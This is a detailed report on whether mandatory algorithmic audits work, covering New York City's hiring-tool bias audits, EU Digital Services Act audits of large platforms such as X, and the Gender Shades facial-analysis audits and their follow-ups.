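In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published a report and 12 had published a notice. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results apply more to professional jobs than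 to jobs in warehouses or restaurants.

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document, with different legal consequences, so the study can't show that about 95% of employers were ignoring the law.

| Why the students found nothing | Would this break the law? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but hasn't heard of the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool isn't covered | Only if it is wrong |
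| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but is withholding it | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No, but it must still publish the audit |
| The document is somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the rule requires a "clear and conspicuous" place |

They call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit report breaks the law, so they can count the employers that comply but not those that violate it.

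The team also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, two supplied audit reports, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Another employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the law didn't cover the tool.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. That could mean the tools were fairly even-handed, but employers with bad results also had a reason not to publish them. A published ratio of 0.7 might help a rejected applicant sue or attract a federal investigation, which could cost far more than the city's fine. One employer had removed its report, which contained low ratios in two areas, before the students began searching. The employer may have stopped using the tool, and it didn't reply to the researchers.

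### What the auditors saw

Auditors are better placed than students to know about unpublished results. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. According to Wright and colleagues, who drew on the same interviews, some auditors thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market had impact ratios below 0.8.

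Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners between July and December 2023, and read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the city's rule. Civil society groups often asked the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) to drop the words "substantially assist", warning that employers would use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted the words to stay, and DCWP kept them. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

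The next obstacle was getting the data. The employer needs the audit, but the vendor often holds the records, and the law does not require the vendor to provide them. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with vendors, and others said that non-disclosure agreements had blocked access.

Once auditors had the records, the rules left them a lot of freedom. One auditor said of a client's dataset that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor denied doing this, but a reader couldn't have checked that from the published ratio.

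Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity, and believed this made bias impossible. DCWP forbids auditors from guessing the missing details, but interviewees said some auditors inferred them from names anyway. One client with no data on gender assumed half of its applicants were women because about half of Americans are.

These are the views of a small group, and several interviewees sold other services that might be in more demand under a stricter law. Their account of how easily an auditor could rig a result is more convincing because it reflects badly on their own trade. They also reported a benefit, which was that some companies began discussing how their hiring tools worked. One interviewee said the audit document helped staff feel entitled to a say in how their company used AI.

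### Inside 116 audits

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, examined the quality of the audits employers did publish. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours collecting every report they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. These included audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

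Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This is not directly comparable with Wright and colleagues' finding that nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, because an audit reports many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count. If an audit had 23 ratios, each with an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, it would have about a 42% chance of having at least one low ratio. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later collection of audits.

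Some low ratios probably arose by chance. If a tool selects half of every group in the long run, and an audit covers 50 applicants in each of the 14 combinations of sex and race, random variation alone would typically produce a highest selection rate of about 62% and a lowest of about 38%, for a ratio of about 0.6. One of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed raised a related objection to the city's formula, which is that the comparison group is not determined until the results are in.

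The pattern of low ratios partly fits this explanation. None came from comparing all men with all women, where the groups are usually largest. In 41% of the sets of results by race, or by race and sex together, that included a low ratio, a non-White group did worse than White applicants. Gerchick and colleagues saw no clear trend in the rest. Real racial disparities could still explain many of the low ratios, and an auditor would need to know the size of each group to judge.

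Other audits couldn't have revealed a disparity. DCWP lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few records, but sets no requirements for it. About 16% of the reports used test data, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores give every group the same chance of being above the median, so the ratios will be close to 1 if the groups are large, even if the tool itself rejects every woman.

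Most reports used data from real applicants, but not necessarily the employer's own. The rule lets an employer rely on records pooled from many companies, as long as it has contributed some of its own or has never used the tool. An employer that adds 100 applicants to a pool of 50,000 could reject all its female applicants without visibly changing the pooled ratio. Gerchick and colleagues found seemingly identical results in reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue tools. Lawful pooling could explain this, but applicants would learn little from such reports about the company they were applying to.

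Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. The rule requires them to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did. Most of these came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining results sometimes compared groups with one that wasn't the most selected.

Readers could easily mistake such audits for proof that a tool is unbiased. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the sex or race of most applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

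### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. The rule requires auditors to leave these people out of the ratios and report how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues instead examined how much including them could change the result.

Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 180 of 400 in group B. The rates are 50% and 45%, and the impact ratio is 0.90. The tool also assessed 100 people whose group is unknown. If they all belonged to group B, its selection rate would be somewhere between these limits:

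lowest rate = selected / (known + unknown) = 180 / (400 + 100) = 36%

highest rate = (selected + unknown) / (known + unknown) = (180 + 100) / (400 + 100) = 56%

The lower limit applies if the tool rejected all 100, and the upper limit if it selected them all. Dividing these limits by group A's 50% gives a ratio between 0.72 and 1.12. The published ratio of 0.90 is therefore consistent with either a clear disadvantage or a slight advantage for group B.

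The range of possible ratios is much wider for small groups. In DCWP's example of a résumé-screening audit, the tool selected 18 of 41 Native American applicants, and the reported ratio is 0.85. The example also includes 250 people of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Native American, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.78.

Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits that gave the number of people with missing details, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. But it's unlikely that everyone with missing details belongs to the same group. When they instead assumed that the missing people were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Under that assumption, group B in the example would gain about 29 of the 100 people, and its ratio would be between 0.84 and 0.97 if group A's rate stayed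 at 50%.

Both percentages show how many tools could have had ratios below 0.8, given what the auditors didn't know, not how many did. The proportional assumption is also doubtful, because people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race.

Auditors could narrow the range without asking applicants for more information, because they know what the tool decided about each person even when they don't know the person's group. Suppose the tool selected 45 of the 100 applicants whose group is unknown. In the worst case for group B, the 55 rejected applicants all belonged to B and the 45 selected applicants all belonged to A. The selection rates would then be 180 / 455 for B and 545 / 1,045 for A, for a ratio of 0.76. In the best case for B, the ratio would be 1.07. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report results for applicants of unknown race or sex, which the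 city doesn't require.

### How the city enforced the law

DCWP relied mainly on complaints. It asks complainants for the tool's name and type, but applicants who never received a notice may not know that a tool exists. In June 2025, Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Mayuga also said that the department wasn't expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration in office when the law passed had given it no new resources to address this.

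The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". When state auditors called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Because most of the auditors' calls didn't get through, a low number of complaints is weak evidence that violations are rare.

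DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence and where the company had posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations. The city's reviewers had not followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

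All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore could not cover employers that had not published one.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to look into why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding unreported violations, or investigate all 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells audits under this law and could gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's.

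The department became more forceful in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, brought a focus on enforcement from the Federal Trade Commission, and that the department has more money and staff. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists among the results a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms over minimum pay, and a judgment against an employment agency for charging job-seekers prohibited fees.

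The change is harder to see for hiring tools. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still described "enforcement gaps" under Local Law 144, and the city's DCWP page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still linked to the 2023 rule and answers. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that the city was building a more concrete strategy on AI and work. Additional inspectors could find employers that wrongly claim an exemption, but under the 2023 rule they would have to establish how much weight each employer gives the tool's score.

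### What a better law could fix

Many of these failures come from choices in the law or its rule, and the researchers who studied them have proposed alternatives.

| Problem in New York | Possible change |
|---|---|
| An employer can avoid the law by describing its process differently | Cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of the weight an employer gives the score |
| Reports are scattered, and employers replace old ones with new ones at the same address | Make employers file each audit in a public register before they use the tool, and keep the old ones |
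| Vendors hold the data but have no duties | Put audit duties on vendors too, where the legislature has power over them |
| The median hides disparities among top scorers | Report ratios at many scores, including the employer's actual cut-off |
| A low ratio requires no response | Set a minimum ratio |

The first change would do the most to end null compliance. If investigators knew that an employer used software to rank applicants, they could treat a missing audit as a violation without finding out how recruiters used the ranking. They would still have to learn that the employer used the software, so the register matters too.

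A minimum ratio, which Wright and colleagues favour even if the number is arbitrary, would need more care. If every group had to reach 0.8, the even-handed tool with 50 applicants in each of 14 groups would usually fail. A regulator could limit the test to larger groups, as the city partly does by letting auditors leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. However, employers in the Cornell study omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, and most of those were for Indigenous groups.

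Any law that requires bias audits would have to deal with small demographic groups, and with missing data, since applicants can decline to state their race. Employers would also still fear lawsuits wherever they must publish evidence against themselves. A legislature could promise that regulators won't use a published audit to penalise the employer, but rejected applicants might then lose some of their best evidence. Auditors would still depend on the audited company for records, and the company could easily supply a favourable selection unless someone checked the source.

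Enforcement depends partly on how the law is designed and partly on funding. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the agency could act without a complaint and rarely did. Any agency enforcing the law would also need staff who can read an audit critically, and DCWP said it had none.

### Why nobody knows whether discrimination fell

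The published ratios can't show whether the law reduced discrimination, even if all of them are accurate. Employers didn't have to publish any before July 2023, so there is no baseline. The set of employers that publish can also change from year to year. Suppose ten employers publish in the first year, five with a ratio of 0.9 and five with 0.7, for an average of 0.8. If the five with low ratios publish nothing the next year, the average rises to 0.9 even though no tool has changed.

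Following the same employers from year to year would avoid this problem, but Gerchick and colleagues found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the 2024 reports seemed to use applicants from the same period as the 2023 reports. Others mixed old and new data, and without version numbers readers couldn't tell whether the vendor had changed the tool. A higher ratio in 2024 could therefore reflect a better tool, different applicants or a different choice of records.

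The audits also cover only the tools. When an employer scraps a biased program, the figures for algorithms in New York improve, but nobody audits the recruiters who replace it, and they might discriminate less or more than the program did. To measure the law's effect on discrimination, researchers would need hiring records from before and after July 2023, including records from employers that never published an audit and from similar employers outside the city.

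## What have mandatory audits of large online platforms shown?

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, the European Commission names the online platforms and search engines that must publish an audit, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This avoids New York's problem of null compliance, because a named service that publishes no audit is clearly not exempt. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, the second round of audits covered 23 services, and all except Temu and XNXX.com published their reports in late 2025.

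### The yearly cycle

1. The platform assesses the "systemic risks" of its service. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. It must consider how its recommender systems, the programs that choose what each user sees, affect these risks.
2. It takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them.
3. It hires and pays an independent auditor to check whether it complied with these duties and the Act's others, such as handling complaints and labelling adverts.
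4. Within a month, it answers the auditor's recommendations, either adopting them or explaining why not.
5. Within three months of receiving the audit, it publishes the documents, with confidential parts removed.

The Act only partly limits the conflict of interest in these commissioned audits. The auditor can't sell the platform other services related to the audit for a year before or after it, accept a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But a platform can replace a strict auditor after one year.

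For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive" if the platform complied, "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor has remarks or suggestions, and "negative" if it did not comply. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who can't get enough evidence may give no conclusion, but must explain why.

The Commission's rules also require auditors to analyse how likely they are to reach a wrong conclusion. Inherent risk is the chance that a platform would break a duty if it had no internal controls. Control risk is the chance that its controls fail to prevent or correct the breach, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it. Financial auditors often multiply the three:

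audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

If the inherent risk is 50% and the control risk is 40%, an auditor who misses a quarter of breaches has an audit risk of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5%. If the auditor relies more on the platform's own statements and so misses half of the breaches, the audit risk rises to 10%.

### X's first audit

X hired FTI Consulting for its first audit, which ran from March to August 2024. X's *Independent Audit* (2024) shows that FTI did some of its own testing. FTI checked how readable X's terms were and searched the archive of adverts. It also found that a tool for reporting illegal content worked worldwide, although X had said it was available only in the EU.

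For much of the rest, FTI relied on internal documents, interviews with X's staff and written assurances. The specialists it needed weren't available, so it cut back its planned tests of the interfaces through which regulators and researchers would get data. It asked several times for the documents behind X's risk assessment but never received them, and it gave no conclusion on whether X had kept them.

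The overall audit opinion was negative. X failed several duties, including those on protecting minors, explaining its recommender systems, preventing manipulative design, and assessing and reducing systemic risks.

FTI's criticism of X's risk assessment was unusually specific. For the sale of illegal goods, X had listed five risks and five controls, then halved its risk rating without linking any control to a particular risk or estimating how much it would help. FTI also objected that X had counted "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", a policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people, only as a safeguard. FTI thought leaving the posts up was also a risk.

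FTI based these findings on the assessment and on interviews. The findings establish that X's reasoning was weak, but not how much illegal trade took place on the platform.

FTI was much less demanding when it assessed researchers' access to public data, and it gave X a pass. It wrote that X had supplied no documented evidence, but that this was acceptable because no regulator had yet made a request. That reason doesn't fit, because researchers apply to X directly. FTI had used almost the same words about X's separate duty to answer regulators. It added that it had reviewed some researchers' applications and seen no unreasonable refusals.

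### X's reply and its second auditor

X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) lists several small changes. X repaired a link to its contact forms in several languages and expanded its help page on recommendations. It also planned to remove the word "might" from some explanations of why a user was seeing an advert.

X rejected the larger recommendations. It said that stronger age checks could require it to collect more personal data than the Act allows, and that it would wait for the Commission's guidance. It also declined to redo its risk assessment, measure whether its safeguards worked, or improve the advert archive. X argued that the Commission was investigating all of these and might interpret the law differently from FTI.

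X then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO. In the audit that X (2025) published the following year, BDO considered 75 requirements. It reached a positive conclusion on 51, some of them with comments. X had had no occasion to carry out another 14, such as responding to an official crisis, so BDO checked only the design of X's procedures for these. It gave no conclusion on the remaining ten because the Commission was investigating X's compliance with them.

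The overall opinion was again negative, but this time because BDO couldn't assess ten requirements. BDO explained that the opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments". It found no failures, whereas FTI had found some. The overall opinions alone don't show this difference.

BDO passed X on duties including the protection of minors, which X had failed a year earlier. The new rating doesn't show whether X had improved or BDO had applied a lower standard.

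### Nineteen negative opinions

In the first round, every report except Wikipedia's included a negative conclusion. In the second, Compact counted 19 negative overall opinions, one positive and one positive with comments. Yet auditors were satisfied with most of what they examined. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) found that the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% between the rounds, while the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%.

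These figures are compatible because a single failure makes the overall opinion negative. If an auditor checks 60 duties and a platform has an independent 6% chance of failing each, it has a 98% chance (1 − 0.94⁶⁰) of failing at least one. At 11% per duty, the chance rises to 99.9%. The overall opinion therefore hardly distinguishes a platform with one minor failure from one with many serious ones.

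The improvement in individual conclusions is also uncertain. KPMG's percentages for positive, positive with comments and negative add up to 100 in both years, so they seem to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no conclusion. At X, the conclusions on manipulative design, risk assessment and risk reduction changed from negative to "no conclusion" in the second round. That would lower the share of negative conclusions even if X had changed nothing. KPMG also sells these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

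### What auditors left out

An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO has a policy of leaving out duties under investigation. It argues that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, counts 14 duties that EY left out of its Facebook audit and six that KPMG left out of its TikTok audit. He finds no basis for these omissions in the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires auditors to assess compliance and makes no exception for duties under investigation. EY also stated that Facebook had cooperated fully, so it couldn't attribute the omissions to a lack of access. FTI's audit of X shows that an auditor can reach conclusions during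 a Commission investigation.

Auditors also avoided judging the quality of risk assessments. Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had matched its risks to safeguards. Only the platform X received a negative conclusion for how it assessed or reduced risks.

The Act requires platforms to do a new risk assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on risks. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search checked the process for deciding when to do one and recommended clearer rules. None judged the result of that process by saying that a particular feature should have had an assessment. To do so, the auditor would have had to decide what counts as critical.

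EY went further in avoiding such decisions. It said in its agreement with Meta, Facebook's owner, that it would not give opinions on how to interpret the law, and its report often used Meta's own definitions of the Act's terms. This affected what EY could find. The Act entitles users to a feed that isn't based on profiling, but campaigners had complained that Facebook didn't keep this setting on after users chose it. EY had not asked whether the Act requires the choice to last, and it didn't mention the problem.

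In their reports, the major firms also stated that they gave no opinion on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms. For YouTube, EY compared the code and documents with Google's public description of its recommender systems. Holznagel found no sign that EY had independently assessed the risks those systems create. The Commission's rules require auditors to test algorithms only if they still have "reasonable doubts" about compliance, but they may do more. Solarova and colleagues showed that such tests are possible without a platform's help by using artificial accounts on TikTok.

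Still, the reports contain facts that outsiders didn't have. Facebook told EY that it interprets "without undue delay" as 72 hours when it answers complaints. It also suspends people for "frequently" posting illegal content only after seven violations in a year, starting with a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Holznagel considers this lenient, and a regulator can now challenge the seven-violation threshold.

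### Consulting the people affected

Recital 90 in the Act's introductory text invites platforms to involve users, affected groups and civil society in their risk assessments. This consultation isn't mandatory, as is also the case for the EU AI Act's impact assessment, so a platform could consult nobody and still receive a positive audit conclusion.

The audits add little outside knowledge. FTI listed its usual sources as public information, X's written statements, X's documents and interviews with experts, but not interviews with users or affected groups. It criticised X for failing to consider how the same words can carry different meanings and risks in different languages, but could only record that this analysis was missing. Speakers of those languages could have supplied examples.

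Holznagel similarly thinks that the large audit firms were reluctant to seek outside expertise. Campaigners had already reported the problem with Facebook's feed setting, so EY could have learned about it by asking them.

### Data for researchers

The Act also gives researchers two ways to get data without relying on the platform's auditor. The first covers public data, such as posts and view counts. Researchers, including those at non-profits, apply directly to the platform. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data.

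The second covers data that only the platform can see, and is open only to "vetted researchers" affiliated with a research organisation. They apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, their security arrangements and whether the project needs the data. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request with a deadline.

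The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it doesn't have the data or if releasing the data would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide. A platform therefore can't simply refuse, but researchers may receive something different from what they asked for.

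This second route became available on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. Before then, it was in the law but could not be used, and BDO recorded no such requests to X up to June 2025. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, note that it is unclear how far the right extends to a platform's technical infrastructure. X might argue, for example, that the unpublished weights in its "For You" ranking are a trade secret. Regulators have a broader power, since they can also require a platform to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them.

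Disputes over access to public data have progressed further. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome for researchers. The year before, the auditors of Facebook and TikTok gave no conclusion on the duty to provide this access. X's contract terms barred researchers from scraping public data, which became part of the Commission's case against the company.

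### Did the audits find the problems first?

The Commission acted before X's auditor, FTI, on most points. It opened its investigation in December 2023, three months before FTI began work. In July 2024, before FTI had finished, the Commission announced its preliminary view that X was breaking the rules on manipulative design, the advert archive and researchers' access. FTI nevertheless passed X on the last two. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over all three.

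| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess how algorithms and other features affect risks | Negative | No conclusion | Still investigating |
| Reduce systemic risks | Negative | No conclusion | Still investigating |
| Avoid manipulative design | Negative | No conclusion | Breach |
| Keep a searchable archive of adverts | Positive, partly with comments | No conclusion | Breach |
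| Give researchers access to public data | Positive | No conclusion | Breach |

FTI and the Commission both faulted X over manipulative design, but for different reasons. The Commission objected to X's blue checkmark, which users could buy and which others might mistake for proof of identity. In its summary, FTI criticised X for having no reliable process to detect manipulative designs and did not mention the checkmark.

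FTI noticed part of the problem with the advert archive. It wrote that the average user would struggle to search the archive and recommended improvements, but still considered X compliant. X declined to make the improvements. After the Commission fined it, X promised better search, among other things. FTI had therefore identified a useful repair more than a year before the Commission's decision.

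FTI reached a conclusion on systemic risks before the Commission did and published detailed reasons. It is unclear whether the Commission has used those reasons. Albert notes that the Commission bases its decisions on its own legal findings, although audits can contribute to the background.

For most other platforms, the audits can't be compared with the Commission's findings because the auditors left out duties under investigation. KPMG gave no conclusion on TikTok's advert archive in 2024, for example. In December 2025 the Commission made TikTok's promises to improve the archive legally binding.

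The Commission has since given an audit a larger role in checking X's fixes. In July 2026, it approved X's plan to improve the archive, screen researchers faster, give them public data for free and stop forbidding eligible researchers from scraping (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit of them. This time, it must carry out all the auditor's recommendations.

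The national regulators, who advise the Commission through a joint board, considered the plan insufficient, partly because of its audit measures. The Commission approved it anyway after clarifying several points. X's deadline is mid-January 2027, so nobody can yet say whether this stricter kind of audit works better.

### Who gains from the audit market

Before the first audits appeared, Terzis and colleagues predicted that much of the power to decide what the Act requires would pass to large accounting firms and their clients. Under the Commission's rules, the platform proposes the benchmarks for its own compliance. An auditor who wants a better benchmark can say so in a "positive with comments" conclusion, but the platform still passes the audit. Platforms could therefore choose auditors whose benchmarks are easy to meet, and over time platforms and auditors would settle on a standard that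 the public had no part in writing.

The "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have an advantage in such a market. They already audit most large companies' accounts, and the Commission added a sentence to the final version of its rules confirming that this doesn't disqualify them. Terzis and colleagues doubt that a firm would readily criticise the recommender system of a company whose accounts it also audits. They also think large firms prefer standard, repeatable procedures, which suit financial records better than questions such as how a feed affects elections. The Act lets auditors leave out anything they can't assess, and Terzis and colleagues expected them to use this exception for the hardest social questions.

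Three of the Big Four accounting firms carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, and EY used Meta's definitions. Auditors used the exception for systemic risks, but they cited the Commission's investigations as the reason, not the difficulty of the subject.

But at least 16 of those 17 audits included a negative conclusion, so the firms weren't simply selling favorable reports. In the second round, KPMG found that negative conclusions were most common on content moderation. Of the 19 platforms in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second. A change isn't suspicious in itself, since some EU rules require companies to change financial auditors periodically. X's change is harder to defend because X rejected FTI's main recommendations and then hired a firm whose industry group advises against judging those duties.

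It is reasonable to treat these audits as a first version, because no one had audited duties like these before and the Act gives little detail on what a good assessment of systemic risk looks like. Yearly publication lets outsiders compare rounds and auditors, which is how Albert and Holznagel found the weaknesses. Holznagel expects auditors to disagree once they interpret the Act for themselves, and thinks this would help, much as conflicting judgments in lower courts help clarify a law.

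Several improvements need no new legislation. Holznagel wants auditors to stop leaving out duties that are under investigation. Terzis and colleagues suggest that regulators publish a list of the information every auditor should receive, and require auditors to name anything a platform refused to hand over. FTI's note about the missing documents shows how useful such disclosure could be.

None of these changes would stop a platform from replacing an auditor it dislikes. Britain's Online Safety Act partly addresses this by letting the regulator, Ofcom, either appoint a "skilled person" to report on a platform or approve one the platform nominates. However, Ofcom expects to reserve these reports for more serious cases, while the EU requires an annual audit of every very large platform.

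## Do audits change how systems behave?

X has promised to improve its advert archive, but someone will need to test the archive afterwards to find out whether it has improved. To show that an audit changed a system, researchers need to take the same measurement before and after the audit. They also need to compare the system with similar unaudited ones and check that the harm didn't just move somewhere else.

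Suppose the invented city publishes the finding that its fraud model flags 6% of honest lone parents, and the vendor's next version flags 3%. In a neighbouring city, a rival model that nobody audited goes from 6% to 4% over the same year, perhaps because both vendors bought better income data. The audit can then take credit for only about one of the three percentage points:

(6 − 3) − (6 − 4) = 1

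Even that point would disappear if caseworkers who distrusted the new version picked out another 1% of honest lone parents by hand.

Most of the evidence on AI audits is weaker than that from the pollution audits in Gujarat, where researchers drew a comparison group at random, but stronger than that from New York's bias audits, which had no baseline.

### Gender Shades and the companies it named

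The best-known evidence concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. They built a set of 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians from six countries, with enough women and darker-skinned people to measure error rates for each group. Random guessing would be wrong about half the time. No product was wrong about more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* page gives error rates between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

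The researchers sent the companies a version of the original audit without company names in December 2017, and published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its system after 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ followed after about six months. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same photographs, which the researchers had not shared with any company, and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

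| Company | Named in the 2018 audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between groups, May 2017 | Gap between groups, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5 points |
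| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4 points |

The gap is the difference in error rate between the group a product classified worst and the group it classified best. In August 2018, all five companies' products classified darker-skinned women worst.

The named companies clearly improved, but it is harder to say whether the audit was the reason. Nobody had run the test on Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point. Raji and Buolamwini also chose them non-randomly, picking Kairos because it had publicly discussed the original audit and Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police.

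Five companies are also too few for a firm statistical conclusion. In August 2018, all three named companies had lower error rates than both of the others. If naming had no effect and the three had been chosen at random, this would still happen one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose three companies from five. So even this result, the most favourable possible, misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

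The timing and the companies' own statements make the case stronger than that calculation suggests. All three companies released new versions within months, and IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they did. Buolamwini and Gebru had worried that poor lighting and image quality might explain some of the errors on darker skin. The follow-up settled that question, because Microsoft almost eliminated its gap on the same images.

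Having outsiders do the second measurement mattered. When IBM replicated the test itself, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%.

### Gains on the audited task

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested in October 2019 whether the improvements extended to other tasks. It used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin, to test products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. Auditors had already publicly tested Microsoft and Amazon on gender, but nobody had publicly audited Clarifai. The table shows the difference in accuracy between each product's best and worst groups.

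| Company | Gender | Age | Smiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.5 points | 8.0 points |
| Amazon | 0.5 points | 29.1 points | 9.8 points |
| Clarifai | 19.1 points | 11.2 points | 3.0 points |

Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors have tested. The gender results fit this suggestion well. Amazon's gap had been 31.4 points a year earlier. Celebrities may be easier to classify than parliamentarians, but Clarifai still had a large gap on the same celebrities.

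The age results are weaker evidence because nobody had measured the age gaps before the audits, when they might have been even larger. Clarifai's smaller gap is also little reason to prefer it. A product can have a small gap because it is inaccurate for all groups, and Clarifai guessed only 55% of ages correctly to within eight years, compared with 74% for Microsoft.

Most critics of facial recognition also worry more about systems mistaking one person for another, which can lead to a wrongful arrest, than about systems misjudging gender. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, including on whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Improving a gender classifier does not prevent these false matches.

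### When the harm moves

Fixing one harm can create another. After Gender Shades, IBM built the Diversity in Faces dataset to help make facial analysis work for more kinds of people. It took the photographs from Flickr, where their owners had licensed them for open use. Neither the owners nor the people pictured had agreed to the photographs being used in a facial recognition dataset. An auditor who only repeated the accuracy test would record the improvement without detecting the loss of privacy.

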